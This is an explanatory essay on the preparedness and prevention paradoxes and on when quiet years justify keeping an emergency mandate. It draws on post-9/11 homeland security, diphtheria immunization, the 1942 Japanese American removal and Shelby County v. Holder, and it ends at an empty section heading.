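# The prevention paradox as an argument for never ending an emergency mandate

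## Two opposite conclusions from the absence of disaster

Governments sometimes set up a special body, or give an existing one special powers, to protect people from a particular danger. When no disaster follows, critics of the body say the threat was never real, while its defenders say the calm proves the body is doing its job and has to stay.

The United States had this argument after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the following year, and by the autumn of 2006 no further international terrorist attack had hit the country. This was a quiet period, a stretch of time under protection in which the feared harm does not occur, and it contradicted the official forecasts. *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?*, by the political scientist John Mueller, reviews those forecasts. In 2003 a group of 200 senior officials and business executives thought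 a strike worse than 9/11 likely before the end of 2004. In May 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, said that 90 percent of the arrangements for an attack on American soil were complete. Five quiet years did little to change expert opinion. Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*, cite a 2006 poll in which 79 percent of experts thought another attack on the scale of 9/11 likely or certain.

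Mueller complained that the people who had predicted imminent attacks often credited the new security measures when no attacks came. Their inference is the argument for continuing: no harm has occurred under the protection, so the protection is working and must stay. Mueller concluded instead that officials had "massively exaggerated" the threat and that there were few or no terrorists in the country.

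He had reasons besides the absence of attacks. The country had also gone without an attack in the five years before September 11, when it was doing much less to protect itself. One or two people with a gun can terrorize a city, as the snipers around Washington did in 2002, so the new measures would have had to be nearly perfect to stop every such plan. The government had just botched its response to Hurricane Katrina and did not look capable of that. Israel had far more extensive security and still suffered attacks.

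The point about small attacks is stronger than the point about the earlier five years. Airport and border security might well stop a plot of 9/11's size but could hardly stop a man with a rifle, so the absence of such small attacks is some evidence that there were few attackers. The earlier five years end on September 10, 2001. If they ended one day later, the period of light protection would include the deadliest terrorist attack on record. Mueller also reports that other governments, with American help, had rounded up thousands of apparent terrorists abroad, so even on his account some protective work may have mattered, though it was mostly foreign police work.

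In Cato Unbound's *Terror Theology* (2006), Mueller says a television host asked Thomas Kean, co-chair of the 9/11 Commission, whether the article was heresy. Kean thought so, because "these people do exist." Mueller had not denied that, and had written that more attacks were possible. He objected that the existence of terrorists in the country had become "an unfalsifiable proposition." The FBI had searched for years without finding a true al-Qaeda cell in the United States, and by Mueller's account, Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, took this as proof that the FBI was incompetent. A similar dispute followed the repair of the year-2000 computer bug.

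### Three ideas that people run together

When protection did work, the critics are wrong to conclude that it was unnecessary. Their mistake is known as the preparedness paradox, in which successful protection makes a danger look smaller than it was.

Long before the term "prevention paradox" was common, British health officials worried that parents who no longer saw diphtheria would stop having their children immunized. Britain began to offer free diphtheria immunization to children across the country in 1940. Cases fell from over 46,000 that year to 962 in 1950, and deaths from 2,480 to 49, according to Millward (2019), in *Vaccinating Britain*. In 1949 the program had reached its target of 75 percent uptake, but in 1951 fewer than 30 percent of children under one were immunized. The Ministry of Health blamed apathy and ran a publicity campaign against it through the 1950s. Yet Millward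 finds that the drop was mainly due to lack of opportunity, because authorities had suspended the immunization campaign in areas where polio was spreading.

The preparedness paradox is also easy to misuse because it applies only if the protection worked. That was a sound assumption for diphtheria, since official statistics showed that immunized people were four times less likely to develop the disease and, if they did, twenty times less likely to die of it. Nobody had similar data comparing protected and unprotected countries for homeland security. Telling Mueller that he had fallen for the paradox would have meant assuming that the protection worked, which he disputed.

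The prevention paradox was originally a different idea. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in *Strategy of prevention* (1981): a measure that brings a large benefit to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. One of his illustrations was Down syndrome. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they accounted for 78 percent of births and so for 51 percent of cases. Mothers of 40 and over had roughly 20 to 50 times the risk but accounted for 13 percent of cases, because there were so few of them. When most cases come from people at low risk, a measure that prevents many cases has to reach many people who would have been fine without it.

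Kelleher (2013) puts numbers on such a measure in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*. Suppose each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of catching and dying from a disease, and a preventive measure halves that chance. The measure prevents 30 expected deaths. Each person's risk falls by 1 in 10 million, which is about the risk of dying that an average American accepts on a car trip.

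Rose's paradox concerns how a benefit is spread across people, not how they judge a danger afterwards, which is the subject of the preparedness paradox. Even if everyone knew exactly how many deaths the measure prevents, each person's share of the benefit would still be tiny. This can be true while the danger is still present. People still die in car crashes, and a seat belt still offers any one driver only a small benefit on any one day.

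The two ideas were similar enough to be confused even before 2020. Rose himself had remarked that prevention earns few grateful patients because its successes are non-events. Simon Chapman, an Australian public-health researcher, treated this as the whole paradox, writing in *The Paradox of Prevention* that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens." In *The Rule of Rescue*, published in The Conversation, he traces the line to his 1996 article and imagines a hospital drama about prevention that asks viewers to tune in next week to learn whether a patient's blood pressure is still down.

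COVID-19 then popularised the looser sense of the term. Where restrictions kept the epidemic below what forecasters had feared, people asked why the restrictions had been necessary, and commentators called this reaction the prevention paradox. In popular use since 2020, the term usually means the preparedness paradox. The same confusion reached academic journals. In July 2020, Sturmberg, Tsasis and Hoemeke wrote in *COVID-19* that the benefits of prevention are hidden and therefore often undervalued or resented, and called this a modern example of Rose's paradox, although hidden benefits belong to the preparedness paradox. The confusion is understandable because both ideas predict weak public support. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, which keeps to Rose's meaning, attributes weak support to the small reward for each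 participant. During a lockdown, a shopkeeper could have resented the rules because they did little for him personally or because the hospitals had never filled up.

Both differ from the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that prevents what it predicts by changing people's behavior. The idea is associated with the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the people mend their ways, and the city survives. The preparedness paradox can follow if the citizens then conclude from the city's survival that Jonah was a fraud. But it does not require a prophecy, since a levee can make a floodplain look safe to people who never heard a forecast of floods. Rose's paradox requires neither a forecast nor a later misjudgment.

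Forecasters are also tempted to invoke the self-defeating prophecy, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. Sometimes this is true, but a false alarm also ends without a disaster.

### Emergency mandates and their endings

An emergency mandate gives a body exceptional powers or resources to deal with a threat, on the understanding that they will last only as long as the threat does. That condition separates it from ordinary protection. Nobody objects when a town keeps its fire department through a year without fires, because the town never justified the department as temporary. To justify warrantless surveillance or rule by decree, however, a government usually has to promise that normal rules will return.

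Some emergencies end with a visible event, such as an army surrendering or a river going back inside its banks. Prevention has no such endpoint, because there is no particular day on which an attack becomes unlikely. A preventive mandate therefore needs a recognizable trigger that ends the powers or at least forces a decision about them. Without one, the powers continue by default, and the people who want them to end must first persuade someone to act.

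Under American law, a national emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president gives notice, within the 90 days before that date, that it will continue (Trump, 2025). Presidents have repeatedly renewed the emergency proclaimed three days after the 9/11 attacks. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) extended it for another year, into its twenty-fifth, "because the terrorist threat continues." A year without an attack cannot contradict this reason, since a threat can continue while nobody attacks. The president therefore has to decide every September whether to renew the emergency, but the deadline does not establish what evidence would justify ending it.

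### Risk under the mandate and risk without it

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the risk of harm while the mandate is in place with the risk if it were removed. A quiet period is evidence of the risk under the mandate, but the decision to end the mandate depends on the risk without it.

Suppose the chance of a disaster under the mandate is 1 in 100 each year. If the chance without it is also 1 in 100, the body achieves nothing and could close. If the chance without it is 20 in 100, the body prevents 19 disasters a century on average. The record under the mandate would look the same in both cases. Critics see a low risk under the mandate and assume the risk without it is also low, while defenders see the same low risk and assume the risk without it is high. Either side may be right, but neither can get its estimate of the risk without the mandate from the quiet period.

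Britain had 962 cases of diphtheria in 1950, with immunization, compared with an average of 58,000 a year in the 1930s, before the national program. A parent who judged the danger by the 1950 figure would have badly underestimated how much disease immunization was preventing.

Even so, the 1930s figure is only a rough guide to what would have happened if the program had stopped in 1950. Children who had already had the injection would have kept some protection, and the number of unprotected children would have grown with each year's births. More generally, the risk without a mandate means the risk if it were removed now. That can be much lower than the risk on the day the mandate began, because some protection lasts after a mandate ends. For example, reinforced cockpit doors stay on the aircraft even if the department that wanted them closes.

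The size of the harm matters as well as its probability, and Mueller tried to settle the case by granting his opponents an enormous risk. He wrote that if an attack on the scale of 9/11 took place every three months for five years, an individual American's chance of being killed would still be about 1 in 5,000. But by Rose's arithmetic, that chance means about 60,000 deaths across some 300 million people. A danger can be small enough for each person to ignore and still large enough to justify government action, so a low individual risk cannot by itself show that a mandate should end.

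### The acute AI risk period

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to create an emergency of this sort. The acute AI risk period is the time when advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe because adequate safeguards do not yet exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit that regards human extinction as a serious danger from AI, hopes for a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period." MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors building the means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI work.

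Regulators of aircraft or medicines learn a good deal from accidents and tighten the rules afterwards. The case for exceptional powers over advanced AI is that the first serious accident could cause irreversible harm, so the controls have to be in place before anyone has seen the harm they are meant to prevent. These powers would be temporary in principle, ending once adequate safeguards exist. But years without a catastrophe could mean that the safeguards had become adequate, that the emergency powers were holding back systems that were still dangerous, or that the danger had been small from the start.

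## What a quiet period can and cannot prove

People who want to keep emergency powers through years like these can put their case as an argument with four premises.

1. The threat was real when the mandate began.
2. The body that holds the mandate is suppressing the threat.
3. Quiet is what people would see if the threat were still live, because the body would be suppressing it.
4. Ending the mandate too early would be disastrous.

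The conclusion is that the mandate should continue. A live threat is one that could still cause the harm if the protection went away.

All four premises can be true even if the threat is gone, because none of them establishes that the threat is live now. The premise about what people would see if the threat were live comes closest, but it does not rule out other reasons for the quiet. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning truck also makes streets wet.

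### Testing the premises

It is often easy to show that the threat was real when the mandate began. After September 11, it was clear that terrorists could kill thousands of Americans. (A mandate that began before any harm, as one over advanced AI would, has to rest on a forecast instead.) But threats fade. Terrorist networks lose their leaders, engineers repair faulty machines, and epidemics run out of people to infect. Suppose a threat was certainly real at the start and has a 10% chance of dying out each year. The chance that it is still live after ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That drop comes from the passage of time alone. If a live threat had only a 1% chance each year of getting past the protection, ten years of quiet would lower the figure only slightly further, to about 34%.

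Showing that an emergency body is suppressing a threat requires a comparison. British health officials, for example, could compare diphtheria in immunized and unimmunized children. Many emergency bodies have no such comparison, so their defenders cite the quiet itself as evidence. This argument is circular, because quiet can be a sign of successful suppression only if there is a threat to suppress, which is what the defenders were trying to prove.

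When protection is good, people would see a quiet period whether the threat was still live or had gone. Allen Downey's *Absence of Evidence* uses the standard Bayesian definition, under which an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. It is not enough that the hypothesis predicts the observation. A quiet year is very likely if the threat is live and protection is good, but it is certain if there is no threat, so by this definition it is evidence against the threat, though very weak evidence.

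Ending the mandate too early would be disastrous only if the threat is live, so the warning of disaster is not evidence that it is. The warning does affect how sure people should be that there is no live threat before they close the body. With enough at stake, even a small chance of a live threat may be reason to continue, but how to weigh the losses is a separate question from how likely the threat is.

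The argument applies equally in any year. A legislature that accepts it in the fifth year should also accept it in the sixth, or the fiftieth, because the threat was real at the start, an early ending would still be disastrous, and the body can take credit for more quiet years.

Defenders of the mandate would also argue for keeping it after a disaster. They would say, reasonably, that the attack or outbreak proved the threat was still present, and many would ask for more powers. The mandate therefore continues whether or not a disaster happens.

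It can be rational to keep a measure whatever happens. A town is right to keep its fire department whether or not last year had fires, because it is full of buildings that can burn. If the defenders of a mandate would also keep it whatever happened, they must have some reason other than the quiet period, and they should defend that reason.

### Ten quiet years, with and without protection

The more surprising a quiet period would be if the threat were still active, the more it should change people's minds.

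Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the threat is live. If it is live, the chance of a disaster each year is 20% without protection and 1% with it. If it is not live, it cannot cause a disaster.

The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability of 50% is 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each quiet year multiplies the odds that the threat is live by the chance of a quiet year if it is live, divided by the chance of a quiet year if it is not. A quiet year is certain if the threat is not live, so the multiplier is simply the chance of a quiet year if it is live, which is 0.99 under protection and 0.80 without it.

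Over ten years under protection, the odds fall to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904 to 1, which is a probability of 0.904 / 1.904, a little over 47%. Without protection, they fall to 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.107 to 1, which is a probability of just under 10%.

| Quiet years | Chance the threat is live, under protection | Chance the threat is live, without protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 44.4% |
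| 5 | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 45.0% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 37.7% | under 0.01% |

Without protection, ten quiet years are enough to bring the probability below 10%. Under protection it would take about 219.

The defenders are therefore right that quiet under good protection does not show that the threat has gone, any more than staying dry under an umbrella shows that the rain has stopped. A critic who concludes from ten uneventful years that the danger is imaginary is treating a fall of two and a half points as if it were one of forty.

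But the defenders often go further and say that the quiet shows the threat remains, which is wrong at any level of protection. The probability in the middle column falls slowly and never rises.

Keeping the mandate may still be the right decision. After ten protected years in this example, the chance of a disaster in the next year is about 0.5% if the mandate stays and about 9.5% if it ends, and most people would keep it at those odds. However, the 9.5% depends almost entirely on the assumption that an unprotected live threat strikes one year in five, and nobody can check that assumption from a quiet period under protection.

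In practice people are unsure both whether the threat is live and whether the body does any good. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that there is no live threat, a 25% chance that there is one and the body cuts the yearly risk from 20% to 1%, and a 25% chance that there is one and the body is useless, so the risk stays at 20%. After ten quiet years, these probabilities become about 66%, 30% and 4%.

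The probability of the defenders' account, in which the threat is live and the body is holding it back, has risen from 25% to 30%. The probability of the critics' account, in which there is no live threat, has risen from 50% to 66%. Both sides can correctly say that the quiet years support their account, which may be part of why ten quiet years so rarely settle the dispute. It has become less likely that the threat was live and the body useless, because that would probably have ended in disaster. But the defenders' case depends on the threat being live, and the probability of that has dropped from 50% to 34%.

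### Why quiet cannot count for the threat if disaster would too

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduces the general rule behind these figures with an example from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, since witches try to appear virtuous. They took fear in prison as proof, and calm as well. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one argument from each pair, and it might have sounded reasonable.

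The rule follows in one step from the definition of conditional probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the threat is live and E a disaster within the next ten years. Then:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability today that the threat is live is an average of the probabilities people would give it after a disaster and after a quiet period, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so if a disaster would raise the probability, a quiet period must lower it.

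The two changes need not be the same size. In the ten protected years of the example, there is about a 4.8% chance of a disaster, which would raise the probability that the threat is live from 50% to 100%. There is about a 95.2% chance of quiet, which would lower that probability by about 2.5 points. The two changes cancel out when each is multiplied by its chance, because 4.8% of 50 and 95.2% of 2.5 are both about 2.4. Because quiet is so likely, the fall is small and easy to overlook, at about a quarter of a point in any single year under protection.

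The rule also shows why officials should not predict their own vindication. If they expect to become more convinced of the threat after ten quiet years, and also after an attack, they should already be more convinced, because waiting cannot add anything to their case.

Quiet can be a bad sign where some noise is normal. If a few shots are fired across a border most nights and one night there are none, a commander might well conclude that the other side is holding its fire before an assault. His reasoning is that silence is more likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. But he then also has to treat an ordinary night of scattered shooting as reassuring. An official who calls a quiet period ominous has to be able to say what activity would normally have occurred.

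### California, 1942

American officials misjudged this problem in early 1942, and more than 100,000 people lost their homes, farms and businesses as a result. On February 19, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which the army used to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, including citizens. The National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066* reproduces the history written by a federal commission that reviewed the decision forty years later. According to the commission, the government conceded at every point that it had no evidence of actual sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the coast.

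Lieutenant General John L. DeWitt, who commanded the army's defense of the region, recommended the removal on February 14. He wrote that there were indications that Japanese Americans were organized and ready for concerted action, and cited as evidence "the very fact that no sabotage has taken place to date." The commission thought it would be hard to concoct "a more vicious, less professional piece of military reasoning."

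Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States, made the same point to a House committee in San Francisco a week later. He said many people believed that because California had seen no sabotage since the war began, the enemy had planned none. He considered the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation." *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, the essay that made the case well known online, quotes a slightly garbled account by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who calls Warren the governor and has him answering a questioner who had pointed out the lack of sabotage. According to the transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (1942), Warren raised the subject himself.

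The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would wait for a Japanese attack on the coast and "would be fools to tip their hands now," and Warren agreed. He reasoned that a few scattered incidents would have put the authorities on the alert and ruined any larger plan.

A comment in *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a later discussion of the same essay, helps show what was right in this by separating three possibilities: a fifth column (a secret group of enemy supporters) that acts openly, one that hides and waits, and none at all. Quiet is strong evidence against open saboteurs, but it can't distinguish hidden ones from none, since both would produce it.

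Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was at first a 20% chance of open saboteurs, a 20% chance of hidden ones and a 60% chance of none, and that open saboteurs had only a 10% chance of staying quiet for ten weeks. After ten quiet weeks, the chances are about 2%, 24% and 73%. The hidden plan that Warren feared has become slightly more likely, but the chance of any fifth column has fallen from 40% to 27%.

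Warren's wording fits this better than critics usually acknowledge. He said the quiet convinced him that the sabotage "we are to get" was timed, like Pearl Harbor. If saboteurs certainly exist, their silence is evidence that they are waiting. His mistake was to treat their existence as certain. He told the committee that anyone who assumed the enemy had no such plan was living "in a fool's paradise," and from then on no further period of quiet could have changed his mind.

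Warren also could not point to any activity that had stopped. The commander on the border can notice a lull because he knows how much shooting there usually is, but Warren did not claim that Japanese Americans had been committing minor sabotage before the war and then suddenly stopped.

The dispute therefore depends on what other evidence people had. Warren brought maps showing Japanese farms next to airfields, oil fields and aircraft factories. He conceded that many were there by coincidence but argued that the pattern as a whole could not be. He did at least offer a comparison, pointing out that Santa Barbara County had Japanese farmers around the strategic sites and none in an equally fertile valley nearby. But when a congressman asked whether the owners might simply have been investors who expected land near factories to rise in value, Warren said this was possible, though he doubted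 it. The maps could not show what the people living there intended.

He also cited a lack of Japanese informants as evidence. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese person had ever given them information about subversion, and every one of them said no. Warren found this almost unbelievable, given how many Germans and Italians came forward. But he told the same hearing that local officers had orders to leave subversion to the FBI. The district attorneys had heard nothing because such information went elsewhere. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in southern California, had a network of Japanese American informants, which he shared with the FBI.

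The people assigned to assess the danger were much less worried. Ringle estimated that about 3% of Japanese Americans, or 3,500 people nationwide, might act as saboteurs or spies, and he thought the authorities could identify them individually. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for Roosevelt, also thought the number of people under reasonable suspicion was small, and no greater among Japanese Americans than in other groups. In a memorandum that appears in the National Archives copy of the commission's chapter, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote that the demand for mass removal rested on "public and political pressure rather than on factual data."

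Warren and the chairman expected sabotage to coincide with a Japanese attack. The attack on Hawaii, which had a large Japanese American population, had already provided a test. The senior FBI agent there testified that nobody had committed sabotage during the raid. Munson saw the significance of this at once and wrote that "an attack is the proof of the pudding." If hidden saboteurs had an 80% chance of striking during the raid, the absence of sabotage cuts the odds that they existed to a fifth of what they were. Someone who had put the chance at 50% should have lowered it to about 17%. The result applies only partly to California, but it is far better evidence than ten weeks in which nobody attacked the mainland in force.

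Warren may not have known about it. Navy Secretary Frank Knox had returned from Hawaii in December and told reporters that some of the most effective fifth-column work of the war had taken place there. The claim was false, and Knox did not repeat it in his official report the next day, but West Coast newspapers had already put it in their headlines. The government did not promptly correct him.

This case is worse than the ordinary argument for continuing a measure, because there had been no mass removal yet that anyone could credit with the quiet. The closest thing to protection was the arrest of individual suspects, and by mid-February the Justice Department held 2,192 Japanese nationals. An official who thought these arrests had prevented sabotage would have had reason to believe that arrests were enough. DeWitt's reasoning instead made the lack of sabotage a reason to start the removal.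 Once the army had carried it out, the same lack of sabotage could have passed as proof that the removal was working and should continue.

Ten weeks is a short time. At the 20% yearly risk in the earlier example, ten quiet weeks without protection would lower a 50% probability only to about 49%. The quiet was weak evidence against a fifth column, but it was not evidence for one. The stronger evidence, from Hawaii and from the intelligence services, also suggested that there was no fifth column.

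### Unfalsifiable, or only untestable by waiting

Mueller's charge of unfalsifiability uses a term from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A theory that fits every possible observation rules nothing out, however impressive it may sound.

The claim that a threat is live usually meets this standard. For example, the claim that al-Qaeda had cells in the United States in 2006 is limited to one country and one year, so a thorough enough search could have refuted it, at least in principle. Popper did think that a claim that something exists is unfalsifiable if it specifies no place or time, because nobody can search everywhere.

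A run of quiet years cannot strictly contradict a claim about chances. Even without protection, a threat with a one-in-five chance of striking each year will produce ten quiet years in a row about one time in nine. A long enough quiet run can still make the claim very improbable. Without protection, this happens within a couple of decades. With protection as good as in the example, it takes centuries, and better protection makes the wait longer. In practice, then, waiting cannot test whether a threat is still live under such protection.

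Defenders of a mandate are correct that a quiet period cannot settle whether the mandate is still needed, and saying so is not a sign of bad faith. Settling the question requires some other method, such as looking for the threat directly or removing some of the protection to see what happens.

The claim becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders reject these other tests as well. The FBI's search for al-Qaeda cells was one such test, and when it found none, Clark Kent Ervin concluded that the FBI was incompetent. He might have been right, and a bad search proves little, but he drew that conclusion after seeing the result. Popper knew that people can rescue any theory by adding excuses afterwards, so he wanted them to agree in advance which observations would refute it. Someone who doubts the FBI's competence should therefore say so before the search begins, and say how good a search would have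 to be for an empty result to count.

An official can make the claim that "the threat is still live" falsifiable by naming a finding that would lead him to withdraw it. If he will not, the claim is unfalsifiable in practice, and the objection is to his conduct rather than to the claim itself. Warren is an example, because it is hard to think of anything Japanese Americans could have done in the spring of 1942 that he would have accepted as a sign that there was no plan for sabotage.

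### The version that survives

A better argument for continuing is available. It does not use the quiet as evidence of the threat at all:

1. Evidence other than the quiet shows that the threat is live now.
2. Evidence other than the quiet shows that the body reduces it.
3. The risk without the mandate is therefore higher than the risk under it, by enough to justify what the mandate costs.

The conclusion is that the mandate should continue for as long as this evidence holds. The quiet period is still weak evidence that the body is effective, since a string of disasters would cast doubt on its effectiveness.

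Good evidence of this kind can easily outweigh a long quiet period. Suppose that, after the ten protected years in the example, police arrest several people with working bombs and a plan to use them, and that such arrests are eight times as likely if the threat is live as if it is not. The probability that the threat is live then rises from a little over 47% to about 88%. Good protection also need not hide other useful signs, such as attacks in similar countries that lack the protection, or a virus that still turns up in sewage although nobody is ill.

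Unlike the original argument, this one needs recent evidence at each renewal. An arrest in the third year is a weak reason to continue in the thirteenth, because the threat may have faded since. If the defenders have no recent evidence in a given year, they have to say so.

DeWitt had something to point to as well, though, so that alone is not enough. The Western Defense Command's *Action Under Alien Enemy Proclamations*, from the army's final report on the removal, lists illicit radio transmissions along the coast, hundreds of nightly reports of signal lights, and submarine attacks on nearly every ship that left a West Coast port in the weeks after Pearl Harbor. It also mentions an FBI raid near Monterey that turned up more than 60,000 rounds of ammunition. If spies really had been signaling to submarines, this would have been the kind of independent evidence that the better argument requires.

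Other agencies investigated the claims about signaling and discredited them. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored the airwaves, had no active case of an enemy alien with a radio transmitter. Its staff found army and navy operators so poorly trained that they were reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. Hoover noted that "arrows of fire" near Seattle had turned out to be a farmer burning brush, and that cattle scratching their backs on the wires had caused the supposed sabotage of one power line. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle told a cabinet colleague that the commission had refuted parts of DeWitt's report, as the Densho Encyclopedia (2012) records.

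DeWitt's command collected the reports, judged them, and used them to ask for greater powers. Evidence that a threat is live is much stronger when someone with no stake in the mandate has checked it. Checking these reports required no new inquiry. The communications commission had looked into the radio reports by the middle of January 1942, and Hoover had given his opinion by February 3, more than two weeks before Roosevelt signed the order, but DeWitt appears not to have asked either of them.

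## The dispute over ending federal oversight of voting rules

In 2013 the United States Supreme Court heard both sides of this argument in *Shelby County v. Holder*, a case about a law that required certain states and counties to get federal permission before changing their voting rules. Congress had passed the law in 1965 as a five-year measure and had renewed it four times. Its defenders cited the good behavior of the places under oversight, but they also had a long record of attempted rule changes that the law had blocked.

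### How the oversight worked

The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but from the 1890s Southern states used literacy tests and similar devices to keep Black citizens from registering. In 1965 the registration rate in Mississippi was 6.7 percent for Black residents and 69.9 percent for white residents. The federal government could sue, but a single case might take 6,000 hours to prepare. When the government won, some states switched to a device that the court order did not cover. The justices' opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, recount this history.

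Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act put the burden on the states instead. Its procedure, called preclearance, required a state or county under oversight to get approval from the Justice Department or three federal judges in Washington before putting any change in its voting rules into effect. The state or county had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating by race.

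A formula in Section 4 of the act determined which places needed preclearance. The original formula covered places that had a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where less than half the voting-age population had registered or less than half had voted in that year's presidential election. Six Southern states met the formula, as did various places elsewhere.

Preclearance had a sunset clause, meaning it would end on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it for five years in 1970, seven in 1975, 25 in 1982 and another 25 in 2006, when the vote was 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The first two renewals added figures from 1968 and 1972 to the formula, but the last two left it unchanged. Supporters of the 2013 ruling saw preclearance as an emergency power that had continued after the emergency ended. In testimony from the Cato Institute, a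 libertarian think tank, one of them said the Court had "declared an end to the state of emergency."

### Roberts and Ginsburg

Shelby County, Alabama, sued in 2010 and won by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that the gap between white and Black voter registration rates in Alabama had fallen from 49.9 percentage points in 1965 to 0.9 in 2004. In Mississippi, the Black rate had overtaken the white rate. He also noted that the Justice Department had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to 0.16 percent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

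Mueller had doubted that there was much of a terrorist threat. Roberts, by contrast, accepted that the discrimination had been real and gave the act much of the credit for reducing it. He disagreed with the defenders of preclearance about the risk of ending it. They said that Section 5 deterred officials who would otherwise discriminate again. Roberts replied that this theory would make the law "effectively immune from scrutiny," because however clean a county's record was, someone could always attribute it to deterrence.

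Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that ending preclearance while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet." She also thought that critics of the law could make an argument that no evidence would defeat. They could say that the law was no longer needed if discrimination fell, or that it had failed if discrimination remained widespread.

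The two justices agreed more on the logic than these passages suggest. In a footnote, Ginsburg wrote that "an unsupported assertion about 'deterrence'" could not justify keeping a remedy forever, but she believed that Congress had supporting evidence. Her umbrella analogy depends on such evidence, just as a person who stays dry under an umbrella can look for drops on it to check whether it is still raining.

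The majority decided the case on narrower grounds than deterrence, holding that Congress could not use a formula based on 40-year-old facts to single out some states. It left Congress free to write a new formula. The Department of Justice's *Jurisdictions Previously Covered By Section 5* notes that the Court did not rule on the constitutionality of Section 5 itself. But without a formula, there was no list of places for Section 5 to apply to.

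### Attempts that the law stopped

Ginsburg cited blocked changes to voting rules as evidence that federal oversight was still preventing discrimination. Between 1982 and 2006, Justice Department objections stopped over 700 changes that the department considered discriminatory. Local officials altered or withdrew more than 800 others.

In 2001, for example, the mayor and the all-white board of aldermen of Kilmichael, Mississippi, canceled the town's election after more Black candidates than ever before entered. The Justice Department made the town hold the election, and voters elected their first Black mayor and three Black aldermen. Someone who looked only at the result would have seen no sign of a problem.

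A blocked attempt is better evidence that the threat remains than a quiet period is, because an attempt is much less likely if the threat has gone. For example, a town council is unlikely to try to cancel an election to keep Black candidates out of office unless at least one member wants them kept out. Blocked attempts also have dates and places, so they can show whether the threat continues and where.

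This evidence has weaknesses too. The Justice Department both ran the program and decided which changes counted as discriminatory, much as DeWitt's command judged its own reports of signaling. Local governments, unlike Japanese Americans in 1942, had a remedy, because they could take a proposal to the three judges instead. A count of blocked changes also does not show how much harm each would have done, since moving one polling place and redrawing a whole state's districts might each count as one change.

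Even the total number of objections is uncertain. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) cites a count of about 2,300 objections among 400,000 proposals from 1982 to 2005, roughly three times Ginsburg's figure. One possible reason is that a single letter from the department can object to several changes. By either count, the department objected to fewer than 1 proposal in 100.

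Roberts took the low rate of objections as a sign that conditions had improved. They probably had, but the rate alone doesn't show it. Suppose officials in one state want to make 100 discriminatory changes a year but submit only five because they expect the Justice Department to block nearly all of them. Officials in another state want to make only five and submit all five. The department blocks five changes in each state, although without oversight the first state would make 20 times as many as the second.

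There was some evidence of this kind of restraint. Congress heard that many local governments consulted the department informally before submitting a proposal, so officials could drop it before it entered the statistics. Komisarchik and White add that almost 14,000 requests for more information also seemed to influence what local governments did.

The objection rate also depends on how many harmless changes officials submit. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that preclearance applied to much more than registration and the ballot box, including changes to candidate rules and the conversion of elected offices into appointed ones. Each additional routine submission lowered the objection rate, even if officials were just as inclined to discriminate. But the number of objections was also low, with only 76 between 2000 and 2012, so routine submissions cannot fully explain the low rate.

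Congress could compare places with and without preclearance by looking at lawsuits under Section 2 of the act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide and which voters can sue to enforce. The Katz study of these lawsuits from 1982 to 2004 found that places under preclearance had less than 25 percent of the country's population but 56 percent of the successful cases, nearly four times as many per person as elsewhere.

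Places under preclearance had more successful voting discrimination lawsuits than other places. Ginsburg noted that this evidence was stronger than it looked, because preclearance should have stopped the most obvious abuses before anyone could sue over them. If officials everywhere were equally inclined to discriminate, places under preclearance should have had fewer successful lawsuits.

Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in the appeals court, broke the same lawsuits down by state. He found that the five worst states outside the formula had worse records than eight of those under it. Arizona and Alaska were under preclearance but had no successful reported lawsuits in 24 years. He conceded that a narrower formula covering Alabama and a few other states might be defensible. His breakdown does not refute the average, but it suggests that the case for continuing preclearance was strong in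 some states and weak in others.

### Earning release

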